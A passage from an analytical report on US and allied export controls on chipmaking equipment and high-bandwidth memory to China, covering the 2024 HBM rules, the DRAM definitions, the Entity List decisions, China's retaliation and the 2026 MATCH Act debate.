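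Not all of this was stockpiling, because Chinese companies were also building many plants for older chips, and foreign-owned plants in China import machines too. But toolmakers called their Chinese customers "non-market demand", meaning that these customers bought for strategic reasons rather than profit. The customs figures also leave out components and spare parts, which South Korean companies were selling to China in large quantities.

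Shortly before the deadline, the Dutch government stopped a few deliveries by partly revoking an export licence for ASML's NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i machines, which cost €80 million to €90 million each. DutchNews' *ASML says Dutch government partly withdrew export licence* (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that the United States had pressed for the revocation. ASML said the decision affected a small number of customers.

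A lithography machine can work for many years, so a late export ban has little effect on machines already in China. T.P. Huang, an independent analyst, estimated that by the end of 2023 SMIC would have legally bought enough advanced DUV machines to process more than 50,000 wafers a month at 14 nm and 7 nm. Industry sources expected SMIC to reach that capacity by the end of 2024. Whatever it had told the sellers, SMIC could decide later how to divide the machines between 14 nm and 7 nm production.

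The machines still needed spare parts, software updates and maintenance, which left governments some influence over them. In October 2023 BIS clarified that its restrictions on servicing by US persons also covered installation. But BIS did not want to stop the servicing of plants for older chips. A site may have production lines for both older and advanced chips, so the supplier has to find out which line will use a part. Until September 2024 the Dutch list covered special parts only for the newer immersion machines, so ASML could support the older ones more freely. American legislators later proposed ending such servicing altogether.

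### Two readings of the phone

Many commentators concluded that the controls had failed. Chinese state media wrote that the phone showed "how ineffective Washington's tech sanctions have been". The Strategist's *Huawei's new Mate 60 phones are a lesson in unintended consequences* called the attempt to hold China at 14 nm one of the policy's "more overt failures". On this view, a large country with enough money and engineers will find a way around any restriction, and the restriction gives it a reason to try harder.

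Others blamed how BIS had written and enforced the rules. In a 2023 letter to Jake Sullivan, the Republican chairmen of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Select Committee on the CCP faulted "the bureaucracy" rather than export controls themselves. They pointed to SMIC's status as a validated end-user, the lithography machines that BIS decontrolled in 2015, and the weak terms of SMIC's 2020 Entity List designation. They wanted full blocking sanctions on SMIC and Huawei. They also noted that Raimondo, who in September had seen no evidence of production at scale, called SMIC's progress "deeply disturbing" in October.

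The timing supports the chairmen on one point. SMIC bought most of what it needed while BIS still allowed the sales, so the phone is poor evidence of what a strict, early ban would have done. But the October 2022 rule was also supposed to push advanced Chinese plants backwards by depriving them of parts and expertise, and SMIC improved instead.

The case of the memory maker YMTC is just as ambiguous. BIS put it on the Entity List in December 2022 with a presumption of denial for all items, and YMTC had to drop plans for a 232-layer flash chip, at least temporarily. Within a year it was reportedly investing in advanced memory again, helped by subsidies, Dutch and Japanese machines, improved Chinese machines, and American machines it already owned.

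Purchase records would help show how far loopholes and delay explain SMIC's 7 nm production. They explain a lot if its production lines consist mostly of foreign machines bought under licence or from allies that had not yet imposed controls. If Chinese machines do much of the critical work, better enforcement abroad would have achieved less. Experts told CSIS in 2023 that Chinese toolmakers could supply less than 10% of the types of advanced equipment a 7 nm plant needs, which favours loopholes and delay as the explanation for that period.

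Evidence of cheating is harder to interpret. The consultancy SemiAnalysis alleged that SMIC was ordering tools for 28 nm production and using them for 7 nm. Other industry sources told CSIS that SMIC was not doing this with complete machines, and that outside traders were diverting only parts and subsystems. If inspectors could have caught such diversion, enforcement failed. But if nobody can tell what a general-purpose machine is making once it is inside a Chinese plant, end-use controls cannot work for such machines, and only a complete ban on selling them to China would have closed the gap.

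Another test, though a slow one, is whether SMIC can keep adding 7 nm capacity after using up its stock of foreign machines and spare parts. Rising yields would be weak evidence, because engineers get better with practice even on old machines.

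## December 2024: high-bandwidth memory comes under control

SMIC could make processors for Huawei, but an AI chip also needs HBM, which Chinese companies bought abroad. The 2022 and 2023 rules covered AI chips and chipmaking tools but placed few limits on memory. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* names Samsung as Huawei's most important HBM supplier. BIS restricted HBM sales to China in a rule announced on December 2, 2024, and published three days later. In the same package, it claimed control over many more foreign-made tools and added 140 organisations to the Entity List.

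### Why BIS added memory

BIS argued that a faster processor needs faster memory, or part of its capacity is wasted while it waits for data. CSIS wrote that AI companies were discussing data centres with a million or more chips, which nobody could afford if the chips stood idle 90% of the time. The argument is strongest for generating text, where memory speed is the limit, and weaker for much of training, where the limit is arithmetic speed. BIS called HBM critical to both.

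BIS also noted that Chinese AI chips relied on imported HBM. Restricting memory could therefore hold back Chinese designs that the other rules had trouble stopping. The restriction would still have an effect if SMIC improved its yields or a front company got processors from TSMC.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave two objectives for the package in its announcement, *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024): to slow China's development of advanced AI that could change warfare, and to impair its development of "an indigenous semiconductor ecosystem". In 2022 Alan Estevez had called the controls purely a matter of national security, and outsiders had to infer the industrial aim from the provisions on Chinese toolmakers. BIS now stated that aim openly, though it still gave security as the reason. Fortune (2024)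 reported that China's commerce ministry called the package "economic coercion".

### Bandwidth per square millimetre

BIS needed a test that would catch HBM but leave ordinary memory alone. It chose

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in GB/s / area in square millimetres

where the area is that of the stack, or of the package if the stack is inside one. Memory needs a licence for China if the result is above 2. According to BIS, every HBM stack then in production exceeded this limit.

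The table shows the results of the test for three generations of HBM and for GDDR6, a common graphics-card memory. It uses rounded areas of roughly 100 square millimetres for an HBM stack and about 170 for a packaged GDDR6 chip.

| Memory | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Area (mm²) | Density | Result for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDDR6 | 64 | 170 | 0.4 | Not controlled |
| HBM2 | 256 | 100 | 2.6 | Controlled, but an exception is possible |
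| HBM2E | 460 | 100 | 4.6 | Controlled, no exception |
| HBM3 | 819 | 100 | 8.2 | Controlled, no exception |

The exact areas make little difference. A GDDR6 chip would need a licence only if it were smaller than 32 square millimetres, and an HBM2E stack would avoid one only if it were larger than 230. HBM2 is the closest case. The exception applies below a density of 3.3 GB/s per square millimetre, so a 256 GB/s stack qualifies if it is larger than 78 square millimetres. The fastest HBM2, at 307 GB/s, needs at least 93 to qualify, which puts it very close to the limit.

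BIS divided bandwidth by area because a limit on bandwidth alone would have been easy to evade. If the limit were 300 GB/s per stack, a manufacturer could replace one HBM2E stack with two of half the size, each running at 230 GB/s, and the customer could put both beside the processor at little extra cost. The bandwidth density would be the same, so under BIS's test both stacks would still need a licence. The test also covers stacked memory that departs from the industry's HBM standard, whatever it is called, if its bandwidth density is high enough.

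Chinese designers can still buy graphics memory, but it is a poor substitute for HBM. Matching the bandwidth of one HBM3 stack would take about 13 GDDR6 chips, which would cover some 2,200 square millimetres instead of 100. The rule does not prevent designers from accepting less bandwidth and building a slower chip.

### Memory that could still go to China

The new exception lets companies ship HBM below 3.3 GB/s per square millimetre without a licence, under conditions meant to keep it out of AI chips:

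- The seller must have its headquarters in the United States or a closely allied country and must not have a Chinese parent.
- The company that designed the finished chip must buy the memory directly. Distributors cannot take part.
- The seller must ship the stacks straight to the packaging plant, which cannot be a Chinese plant that also makes advanced-node chips.
- The finished chip must stay below the performance thresholds for AI chips, apart from some work that a temporary licence covers.

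A packaging plant owned by an American or allied company confirms in writing that it has packaged the memory and sent it to the right customer. Any other plant must return the finished chips to the seller, who counts the stacks inside them before passing them on. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C71* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024) explains that this step lets the seller confirm that nobody has diverted any stacks. If more than 1% are unaccounted for, the seller must stop dealing with that customer and plant until it finds out why. If it cannot, it must report the gap to BIS within 60 days.

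These checks are stricter than anything BIS had required for chipmaking tools. They suit memory because each stack ends up in one package, where it can be counted, whereas a lithography machine inside a Chinese plant can switch from one kind of chip to another. The checks matter because HBM2 is still useful, although CSIS notes that it came out in 2016. Eight stacks, the number in Huawei's Ascend 910C, would supply about 2 TB/s, roughly 60% of the bandwidth of an H100. Officials told CSIS that they had deliberately left HBM2 available under tight conditions.

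For all other HBM, the seller needs a licence. BIS presumes approval if neither the headquarters nor the ultimate parent of the recipient in China is in China or another country under a US arms embargo, so an American company's packaging plant in China would probably get a licence. BIS presumes denial for everyone else. The requirement also applies to Chinese-owned companies outside China. CSIS gives the example of Huawei, which cannot avoid the rule by buying through a subsidiary in Vietnam. The rule covers SK hynix and Samsung because BIS extended its existing foreign direct product rule for AI chips to HBM.

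BIS also issued a temporary general licence, valid until December 31, 2026, for foreign-owned plants in China that assemble or test products containing HBM. AI chips must go to final users outside China and the other restricted countries, but products such as consumer electronics can go anywhere.

The HBM entry covers only memory sold separately. Once memory stacks are packaged with a processor, the whole package counts as a processor, and the performance thresholds for AI chips determine whether it needs a licence. The base die at the bottom of a stack does not change the classification, because it only manages the memory's traffic. BIS considered those thresholds sufficient. Nvidia could therefore go on selling China the H20, which contained HBM3 and was designed to stay within the 2023 limits, while Huawei could no longer buy the same memory for its own chips. CSIS expected this to give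 Nvidia a lasting performance advantage over its Chinese rivals. The rule also let Chinese AI developers continue to get some fast memory inside Nvidia's chips.

### A new definition of advanced DRAM

Restricting imports of HBM would achieve little if Chinese companies could buy the equipment to make it. Since 2022, exporters had needed a licence to supply any plant they knew made DRAM with a half-pitch of 18 nm or less. But half-pitch measures only how fine the lines on a die are, and BIS worried about two ways a plant could fit more memory into the same space without making the lines finer.

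The first is a more compact cell. In the usual layout, the area of a DRAM cell is about

6 × half-pitch²

At 18 nm this comes to 1,944 square nanometres, or 0.0019 square micrometres. With the same half-pitch, a layout that needs only four times the square of the half-pitch would take up 1,296 square nanometres, so 50% more cells would fit on the die.

The other way is to stack the dies. An HBM stack of eight 16-gigabit dies, covering 100 square millimetres, holds 1.28 gigabits per square millimetre, while each die holds an unremarkable 0.16. A plant could build such a stack from dies with a half-pitch above 18 nm and stay outside the controls.

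BIS therefore replaced the half-pitch criterion with two tests. DRAM now counted as advanced if its cells were smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres or if it held more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre, measured over the whole stack or package. The first test covered the compact cell, and the second covered the HBM stack.

BIS had taken both numbers from an industry roadmap's description of 18 nm DRAM and had to correct them within six weeks. The roadmap describes a theoretical model, and real chips that manufacturers class as 18 nm have larger cells, so some plants that BIS had meant to cover since 2022 fell outside the new definition. In January 2025, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) raised the cell-area threshold to 0.0026 square micrometres and lowered the density threshold to 0.20 gigabits per square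 millimetre. By the formula above, the new cell area corresponds to a half-pitch of about 21 nm. The rule also extended the definition to any DRAM with more than 3,000 through-silicon vias per die, a feature of dies made for stacking.

BIS presented these changes as a clarification of what it had always intended, but acknowledged that they extended controls to DRAM plants the December definition had not covered. For a memory maker that is not on the Entity List, a number in the definition can determine whether American companies may supply its plant with ordinary equipment.

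### Tools for stacking and multi-patterning

By BIS's count, the package put new controls on 24 types of chipmaking tool and three types of software. BIS requires a licence to send a tool to any plant in China if it is used only for advanced chips or designed specifically for them. For tools that also have legitimate uses in making older chips, it requires one mainly when they are going to certain listed companies or to a plant known to make advanced chips.

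Two of the machines in the first group make the through-silicon vias in HBM. One etches the holes, and is controlled if it can make them at least ten times as deep as they are wide, at more than 7 micrometres a minute, with less than 2% variation across the wafer. BIS set the speed and evenness limits because mass production depends on them, and it believed that older products did not need such deep, narrow holes. The other machine etches silicon from the back of the wafer to expose the buried ends of the vias. It has to correct for small differences in thickness left by the grinding, or some vias will stay covered.

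BIS also covered tools for making the DRAM dies themselves. Each memory cell stores its bit as a charge in a capacitor. As cells shrink, the capacitors get narrower and must get deeper to hold enough charge. The second group includes machines that can etch holes less than 40 nm wide and more than 30 times as deep, and machines that line such holes with an insulator. The first group includes machines that can line holes more than 200 times as deep as they are wide, a capability that future DRAM with cells built in three dimensions will need.

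Several other controls targeted multi-patterning, which SMIC had used to make 7 nm chips without EUV. Tools that make each patterning pass cheaper or more accurate partly make up for the lack of EUV. The controls cover instruments that measure how well successive patterns line up, and machines that deposit the hard carbon films that protect parts of the wafer during etching. BIS also restricted software that splits a dense pattern into several printable ones or corrects distortions that arise in printing, as well as products that help a DUV machine process more wafers.

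BIS also clarified that a software key needs the same licence as the program it unlocks. If BIS adds a company that uses American design software to the Entity List, the supplier may need a licence to renew the company's access, even though the program is already installed.

The package also loosened some controls. BIS moved seven kinds of equipment from the first group to the second, including less advanced DUV machines and some tools for etching, cleaning and heat treatment, because plants making older chips used them widely. Sellers then needed a licence to ship this equipment to only some plants in China, rather than to all of them.

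### Reaching machines made abroad

BIS said Chinese companies had kept buying foreign tools that depended on American technology. It responded with two new foreign direct product rules. One covered the most advanced machines, and the other covered its most important targets on the Entity List, which it marked with Footnote 5.

| | Equipment rule | Footnote 5 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tools covered | The most advanced, which need a licence for all of China | A much longer list, including tools for older chips |
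| Buyers covered | Anyone in China or another country under a US arms embargo | At first, 16 listed organisations |
| Main exemption | Shipments from 33 named countries or from any with equivalent controls | Generally, shipments from the same 33 countries |

The Bureau of Industry and Security gave the footnote to nine newly listed organisations and seven already on the list. They included plants connected to Huawei, subsidiaries of SMIC, and XMC, which was developing HBM and was a subsidiary of the flash-memory maker YMTC, according to Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance*.

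A single chip made with American equipment can bring a machine under either rule, but a toolmaker in Singapore may not know what equipment its chip supplier uses. BIS therefore told companies to treat any chip in a covered tool as a warning sign that a rule applies, and to resolve the question before selling. Its supply-chain data showed that American tools were so common in chip plants that it could presume every chip had passed through at least one. BIS also set the share of American content needed for control at zero for covered tools that contain a US-origin chip.

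CSIS points out that this reasoning could in principle cover every chipmaking tool in the world, even a Chinese machine containing Chinese chips. BIS cannot enforce the rule on sales between Chinese companies. The rule's real targets are American and allied companies, which have a lot to lose if BIS catches them breaking it.

The 33 exempt countries include Japan, the Netherlands, Germany and Britain. BIS said their governments belonged to international export control groups and had the authority to impose their own restrictions on the important tools. The exemption depends on where a shipment starts, so a Japanese company cannot avoid Japanese controls by shipping from a factory in Malaysia. The new rules made moving abroad less useful for American toolmakers, which had been expanding production overseas to keep selling to China, and for ASML, which had threatened early in 2024 to move operations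 out of the Netherlands.

South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel are not on the list, although all matter to the equipment industry. Officials told CSIS that the exemption gave South Korea an incentive to adopt controls like those of Japan and the Netherlands. But the South Korean government might prefer not to adopt its own controls, since China would have less reason to retaliate against a country that was only complying with an American rule.

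### The new names on the list

Most of the 140 additions to the Entity List were Chinese toolmakers and their subsidiaries. The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) adds that BIS also listed some suppliers and shell companies that it thought might pass goods to Huawei or SMIC.

The 2022 rule should already have kept American goods from many of these companies, but it relied on sellers knowing what their customers were doing. Industry sources told CSIS that SMIC, Huawei and YMTC had deceived American exporters through networks of shell companies and partner firms. Exporters had asked BIS to name the plants it was worried about. A list of names also helps allied governments, which have fewer staff to investigate buyers. The allies also had no comparable controls on selling components to Chinese toolmakers, a gap CSIS thought the listings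 would help close.

BIS also published eight new warning signs that sellers must look into. One is an order for advanced equipment from a plant that claims to make only older chips. Another is a new customer whose managers or lead engineers also work for a listed company, especially if the customer wants the same goods the listed company used to buy. A third is a plant connected to one that makes advanced chips so that wafers can pass between them. BIS treats the two buildings as one unless the seller can show that the connected plant is not making advanced chips. These warnings make it harder for a seller to claim ignorance, but the seller still does the investigating and loses the order if it finds a problem.

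BIS put XMC on the Entity List with a Footnote 5 designation but also created a licence exception for restricted plants that are not currently making advanced chips. XMC was the only company that qualified. Suppliers can ship it less sensitive equipment without a licence if they notify BIS 45 days ahead. They must also report each installation and confirm every year that the machines are not making advanced chips. BIS argued that the notices and reports would let it monitor a plant with a legitimate business in older chips. CSIS objected that XMC was reportedly Huawei's main partner for making HBM and arguably the most important company through which YMTC's network had got American tools. The reports give BIS more information than it usually has about a listed plant, but they come from suppliers who want to keep XMC as a customer and who get most of their information from XMC.

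### Five months' notice

The rule took effect on December 2, but companies did not have to comply with the HBM controls or the new rules on foreign-made tools until December 31. Shipments on their way to port on January 6 could still be completed by February 3. BIS said companies needed time to classify their products. Its 2022 manufacturing controls had taken effect the day they were announced.

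Chinese companies had about five months to stockpile HBM, and the grace period accounted for only the last month. Reuters reported in late July 2024 that the United States would probably restrict HBM, and by early August Chinese companies were stockpiling it on a huge scale, according to CSIS. CXMT reportedly began buying equipment for making HBM even earlier, in February, shortly after American commentators had suggested that such equipment was a logical next target.

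CSIS calls the delay one of the greatest weaknesses of the American approach. The United States and its allies had managed about one major update a year, while Chinese companies could place large orders within weeks. In ChinaTalk's *Biden’s Final Export Control Salvo Misfires*, Gregory Allen of CSIS attributes the slow pace to the complexity of the rules and the number of parties. Several US departments had to agree, American companies lobbied all of them, and Washington had to negotiate with Japan and the Netherlands so that their companies would not replace American suppliers.

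This explains the months before the announcement better than it explains the last four weeks. HBM came from three companies, all under US jurisdiction once BIS extended its rule, and no Japanese or Dutch supplier could have replaced them, so BIS could have restricted memory separately and sooner. The effect of waiting also differs by product. A stockpile of memory postpones a shortage, because each stack is used up in one AI chip, but the equipment CXMT bought in 2024 can keep producing for years.

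### Why CXMT was left off

CSIS thought CXMT was one of only two Chinese companies with a credible path to advanced HBM, and CXMT was open about its plans to mass-produce HBM2. Yet BIS did not put it on the Entity List. In a press briefing covered by The Decoder, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo called the new controls the "strongest ever enacted" of their kind, but CXMT, the company best placed to replace the banned imports, could still buy many foreign tools.

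CSIS attributes CXMT's omission from the list to toolmakers' reluctance to lose sales to a company that was expanding very quickly and buying enormous amounts of equipment. A second explanation is pressure from Japan. DIGITIMES, citing sources in China's supply chain, reported that Japan had played a crucial role in keeping CXMT off the list, and Silicon UK's *US Exempted China DRAM Makers From Controls ‘Under Pressure From Japan’* relays a similar account from the South China Morning Post. CSIS calls the DIGITIMES report unconfirmed, but suggests that Japan may have threatened to keep licensing sales to CXMT even if the United States listed it. American companies would then have lost the business to Japanese ones, much as they had lost orders to Aixtron and Micronic twenty years earlier.

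The two explanations are compatible, since Japanese toolmakers had as much to lose as American ones. Both rest only on anonymous sources and inference from CXMT's purchases. But if Tokyo made the threat, it is the better defence of the decision, because Washington would have had to choose between a weak control and none.

Defenders can also point out that CXMT's purchases were restricted. Suppliers needed a licence to send the most advanced tools for through-silicon vias to any plant in China, and American companies could not knowingly supply a plant that made advanced DRAM. CSIS replies that equipment for ordinary memory helps too. Each foreign machine that CXMT buys for older DRAM spares Chinese toolmakers from having to develop one, and gives CXMT experience it can later apply to HBM. Lacking EUV also holds back a memory maker less than a logic plant, and Micron had not planned to use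 EUV until 2025.

In January 2025 BIS narrowed the gap without listing CXMT. It corrected the DRAM thresholds and extended the Footnote 5 rule on foreign-made tools to any plant that makes advanced logic chips or DRAM, listed or not. If CXMT's production lines meet the corrected definition, a toolmaker in Singapore now needs a US licence to supply them. A Japanese company shipping from Japan still does not, so the change did little to override the reported Japanese objection. CXMT was still not on the list in mid-2026, according to AppleMagazine.

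## 2025 and 2026: bargaining, retaliation and the MATCH Act

The second Trump administration, which took office in January 2025, kept the controls on HBM and chipmaking tools but began to trade other export controls for concessions from China. Alan Estevez had said in 2022 that BIS did not weigh trade against national security, but in November 2025 BIS suspended a major rule under a trade truce, after China had threatened to withhold rare earths. By December 2026 Congress was preparing to write tighter equipment controls into law through the MATCH Act, a bill that would leave the president less to bargain with.

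### Memory in the trade talks

In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials had told experts in Washington they wanted looser controls on HBM as part of a trade deal. The report relied on unnamed sources, but the request is plausible because Huawei needed imported HBM for its AI chips. The truce that autumn left the HBM controls in place.

China could still get HBM inside finished AI chips, because BIS classifies a package of processor and memory as a processor. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell China the H20, or any other chip that matched the H20's memory or interconnect bandwidth. The H20 is much slower than the H100 at arithmetic, but it reads memory at 4 TB/s, while the H100 reads it at 3.35 TB/s. In theory, the H20 could generate up to 57 tokens a second for a single user of a 70-billion-parameter model, compared with up to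 48 for the H100.

The administration reversed itself in July and let Nvidia sell the H20 again. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to sales of the H200, which has 141 GB of HBM3E with a bandwidth of 4.8 TB/s. In January 2026 BIS began to review applications case by case for such chips that were below limits on arithmetic performance and memory bandwidth. The bandwidth limit was 6.5 TB/s, about a third of the bandwidth of Nvidia's Rubin. The case-by-case policy for the H200 was still in force in December 2026, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

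These sales are hard to reconcile with one of BIS's two reasons for controlling HBM, slowing China's development of advanced AI. If SK hynix applied for a licence to sell a Chinese chip designer the same six stacks that are in an H200, but without the processor, BIS would review the application with a presumption of denial. The sales are easier to reconcile with the other reason, holding back China's chip industry, because the memory arrives attached to an American processor and Huawei cannot readily use it in its own designs.

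### The Affiliates Rule

Chinese companies could get around the Entity List by buying through subsidiaries that BIS had not named. In September 2025 BIS tried to prevent this with the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions on listed companies to any foreign company in which they held at least half the shares. Their holdings counted together, so the rule covered a customer if one listed company owned 30% of it and another owned 25%.

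BIS no longer had to find and list each subsidiary, but exporters had to find out who owned their customers. The rule would still not have covered sister companies such as SwaySure and Pengxinxu if the listed company owned no shares in them. A listed company could also reduce its stake in a subsidiary to 49% to avoid the rule.

The rule was in force for about six weeks before BIS suspended it on November 10, 2025, as part of the truce with China.

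### How China retaliated

China refines most of the world's rare earths and produces nearly all of its gallium. It began to use this position in July 2023, days after the Dutch government published its controls on lithography machines. The Chinese government required licences for exports of gallium and germanium, which are used in products such as radar chips and fibre optics. It extended the requirement to some kinds of graphite later that year.

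In December 2024, the day after BIS announced the restrictions on HBM, China's commerce ministry tightened its own export controls by stopping nearly all exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States. It also began to check the users of exported graphite more strictly, according to People's Daily Online's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

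Rare earths gave China more leverage, because the magnets made from them go into cars, weapons and industrial machines. In April 2025, after Trump had sharply raised tariffs, China began to require licences for seven rare earths. The licences came slowly, and some carmakers stopped production for lack of magnets. The US government responded in May by restricting sales of chip-design software to China. In July, after China had agreed to speed up its rare-earth licences, BIS lifted the restriction, and the main suppliers, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, resumed sales. BIS imposed and removed this control on an important chip technology within about six weeks, which suggests that the control was mainly a bargaining tool.

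China went much further on October 9, 2025, less than two weeks after the Affiliates Rule appeared. It made seven announcements, four of them about the rare-earth supply chain, according to a law-firm overview on Mondaq. In one, China claimed authority over certain foreign-made goods if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. A Japanese company could therefore have needed China's permission to sell a component to a Taiwanese one. This was China's counterpart to the foreign direct product rule. China also copied the Affiliates Rule by including companies at least half owned by those on its own watch list.

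Chinese officials would judge applications case by case if the rare earths were for making logic chips at 14 nm or below, memory chips with 256 layers or more, or AI with potential military uses. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on technology policy, calls these criteria almost identical to the American ones. That is true for logic chips, but BIS controls flash memory from 128 layers, so the Chinese rule was looser for memory. Case-by-case review is also milder than a presumption of denial. Still, the world's leading chipmakers and their suppliers would have had to tell Chinese officials what they were making. China would have gained a chokepoint and the kind of information that Farrell and Newman associate with control of a hub.

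Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff, then met Xi in South Korea on October 30 and agreed to a truce. China suspended the October rules and its ban on mineral exports to the United States, and BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year. Chinese retaliation had made the US government give up, at least temporarily, a rule it had justified on security grounds. The controls on HBM and tools stayed in place. Either the administration valued them more or China did not press as hard for relief.

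The suspension of the Affiliates Rule was due to end on November 9, 2026. American and Chinese officials held an eighth round of trade talks that September, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of measures on 11 US entities for two months* (2026). In November, both governments extended their concessions by about two months.

| Suspended measure | Imposed by | Suspension extended to |
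|---|---|---|
| Affiliates Rule | United States | January 10, 2027 |
| Ban on exporting goods with military uses to 16 US organisations | China | About January 10, 2027 |
| Ban on trade with and new investment by 11 US organisations | China | About January 10, 2027 |
| Ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the US | China | January 27, 2027 |

Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) attributes the Chinese decision to the September talks. The American notice, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), gives no reason. BIS had presented the original rule as a way to stop evasion, and the notice does not suggest that evasion has declined. Each government can now restore its measures within weeks if the talks go badly.

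### China's draft controls on memory technology

China prepared new controls despite the truce. On October 16, 2026, it proposed adding 40 technologies to its export control catalogue. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that 14 would be banned from export and 26 restricted, meaning that companies could export them only with a licence. The restricted group includes methods for designing 3D flash memory and AI chips that combine several dies in one package. Downing's *China’s draft export rule threatens Samsung and SK hynix’s reported patent licensing* (2026) reports that the draft also covers DRAM technology but not finished chips or drives.

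The flash-memory maker YMTC has the most obvious stake in this. It makes memory cells on one wafer and their control circuits on another, then bonds the two together. Samsung and SK hynix plan to use wafer bonding in their next generations of flash, and both have reportedly discussed patent deals with YMTC. According to HardverFokusz.hu's *Kína korlátozza a memóriachip-tervezés exportját* (2026), a memory design would need a licence if it used wafer bonding, transferred data at 1.5 gigabits a second or more, or held at least 8 gigabits per square millimetre. The density threshold must be meant for flash, since BIS counts DRAM as advanced above 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre.

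One part of the plan took effect immediately. The commerce ministry's announcement of the draft, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), requires companies to register before they sell or license any of these technologies abroad, or before a foreign owner takes control of them. The requirement also covers deals already under way, so Chinese officials can follow any talks between YMTC and the Korean companies before the licensing rules are final.

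The ministry said the draft was routine and did not target any country. The draft probably has little effect on HBM today, but that could change once memory makers adopt hybrid bonding, which relies on similar skills. It would also reverse the usual positions in this dispute, with China restricting a memory technology that its foreign competitors want.

### Yearly licences for foreign plants in China

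The US government also tightened export controls on allied companies' plants in China. Samsung makes flash memory in Xi'an, and SK hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and flash in Dalian. In 2023 BIS expanded their validated end-user status, which let them receive American tools without individual licences, but it revoked that status at the end of 2025. Nam (2026) explains in *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion* that SK hynix now gets annual licences for limited quantities of some equipment, but none for expanding capacity or upgrading technology. TSMC's plant in Nanjing also lost its status, and TSMC announced in January 2026 that it had received an annual licence.

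Reports differ on how strict the new system is. In October 2026 Reuters reported that Samsung and SK hynix were upgrading their Chinese plants to make more advanced memory, according to a summary in the Russian newspaper Kommersant (*Reuters*, 2026). Samsung said it was working closely with Washington. The companies may be using tools that need no American licence, or BIS may be more flexible in practice than its stated policy suggests.

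The United States was not flexible about Dalian, where SK hynix wanted to fill an empty cleanroom with American tools. The company planned to use the revenue to help its American subsidiary, Solidigm, build two flash-memory plants in New York State for about $45 billion. ifeng's *美国推迟SK海力士大连工厂设备出口许可 纽约450亿美元建厂计划遇阻* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters report, says that Solidigm executives met Commerce officials nearly ten times from late August. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other officials seemed excited about the investment. But Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, insisted in late October that the United States did not want more American tools going to China for upgrades or expansion.

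In December Solidigm gave up its option to lease the New York site, according to Ma (2026), in *SK Hynix scraps $45 billion New York chip plan*. A spokesperson for the state's governor blamed the federal government for failing to clear the way. Solidigm said it was still looking at sites worldwide, so it may have had other reasons, or may yet return to New York. Even so, the administration had passed up a large investment in the US to keep tools for ordinary flash memory out of a Korean-owned plant. Lee (2026), in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, argues that Washington cannot risk alienating Korean chipmakers, and US controls on HBM do depend on two of them.

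### Chips in overseas data centres

Chinese companies can also use American AI chips, and the HBM inside them, by renting computing power abroad. BIS moved to restrict this a week after extending the truce. Since November 19, 2026, companies have needed a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS also began requiring licences for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because it feared buyers there would pass them on. Many American-owned buyers in those countries are exempt.

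Under the same rule, chip factories must presume that an advanced logic chip from an unapproved designer is a restricted AI chip, and BIS narrowed the ways they can show otherwise. The presumption should make it harder to repeat the Sophgo case, in which a TSMC chip ended up in a Huawei processor.

### What the MATCH Act would do

The MATCH Act would go further than BIS has in controlling tools made by allied companies. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to add it to the annual defence bill, along with two bills on AI chips. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, as Faisal notes, so measures attached to it have a much better chance of becoming law than they would alone.

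Stan (2026), in *Jetten says Europe must decide ‘our own economic future’ on MATCH Act*, describes the version that the House and Senate released on December 8. It has four main provisions:

- Allied governments get 150 days to match US controls on advanced chipmaking equipment. After that, the United States applies its own rules to their companies' tools.
- Companies need a licence to service equipment in Chinese chip plants.
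- Plants in China that belong to non-Chinese companies are exempt.
- The rules expire after five years.

The first provision would replace the exemption that BIS gave the Netherlands, Japan and 31 other countries in December 2024. Under the Act, allies could keep control of their own licensing only by adopting American standards.

ASML's sales of older DUV immersion machines, such as the NXT:1980i, are most at risk. A Chinese plant that makes 28 nm chips may still be able to buy these machines, but if the Netherlands had to restrict them for all Chinese-owned plants, ASML would lose the sale whatever chips the buyer said it planned to make.

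The servicing provision could have a faster effect, because it would also cover the foreign machines that Chinese plants already own. It would give the United States some control over the work of Dutch and Japanese engineers, whom the restrictions on US persons do not cover. The effect would depend largely on how BIS reviewed the applications. If it refused most of them, yields would probably fall as machines drifted out of alignment, though Chinese engineers could take over some of the maintenance.

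### The arguments over the Act

The House Select Committee laid out much of the case for such a law in its 2025 investigation of the toolmakers. It found that Chinese companies had bought $38 billion of equipment from the five leading toolmakers in 2024, mostly without breaking any rule. It wanted the allies to match US restrictions on both sales and servicing. A restriction that covers every Chinese-owned plant also applies regardless of what sellers know about their customers. American toolmakers have a commercial reason to want equal treatment, since they currently lose some sales that Japanese or Dutch competitors may still make.

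Support in Congress grew after a scandal at Nvidia and Senate testimony by its chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to Stan. Lawmakers had questioned the company about missing AI chips. The scandal strengthened the case for the two AI chip bills more than for the MATCH Act, since chip smuggling has little bearing on lithography machines, but the three bills have moved through Congress together.

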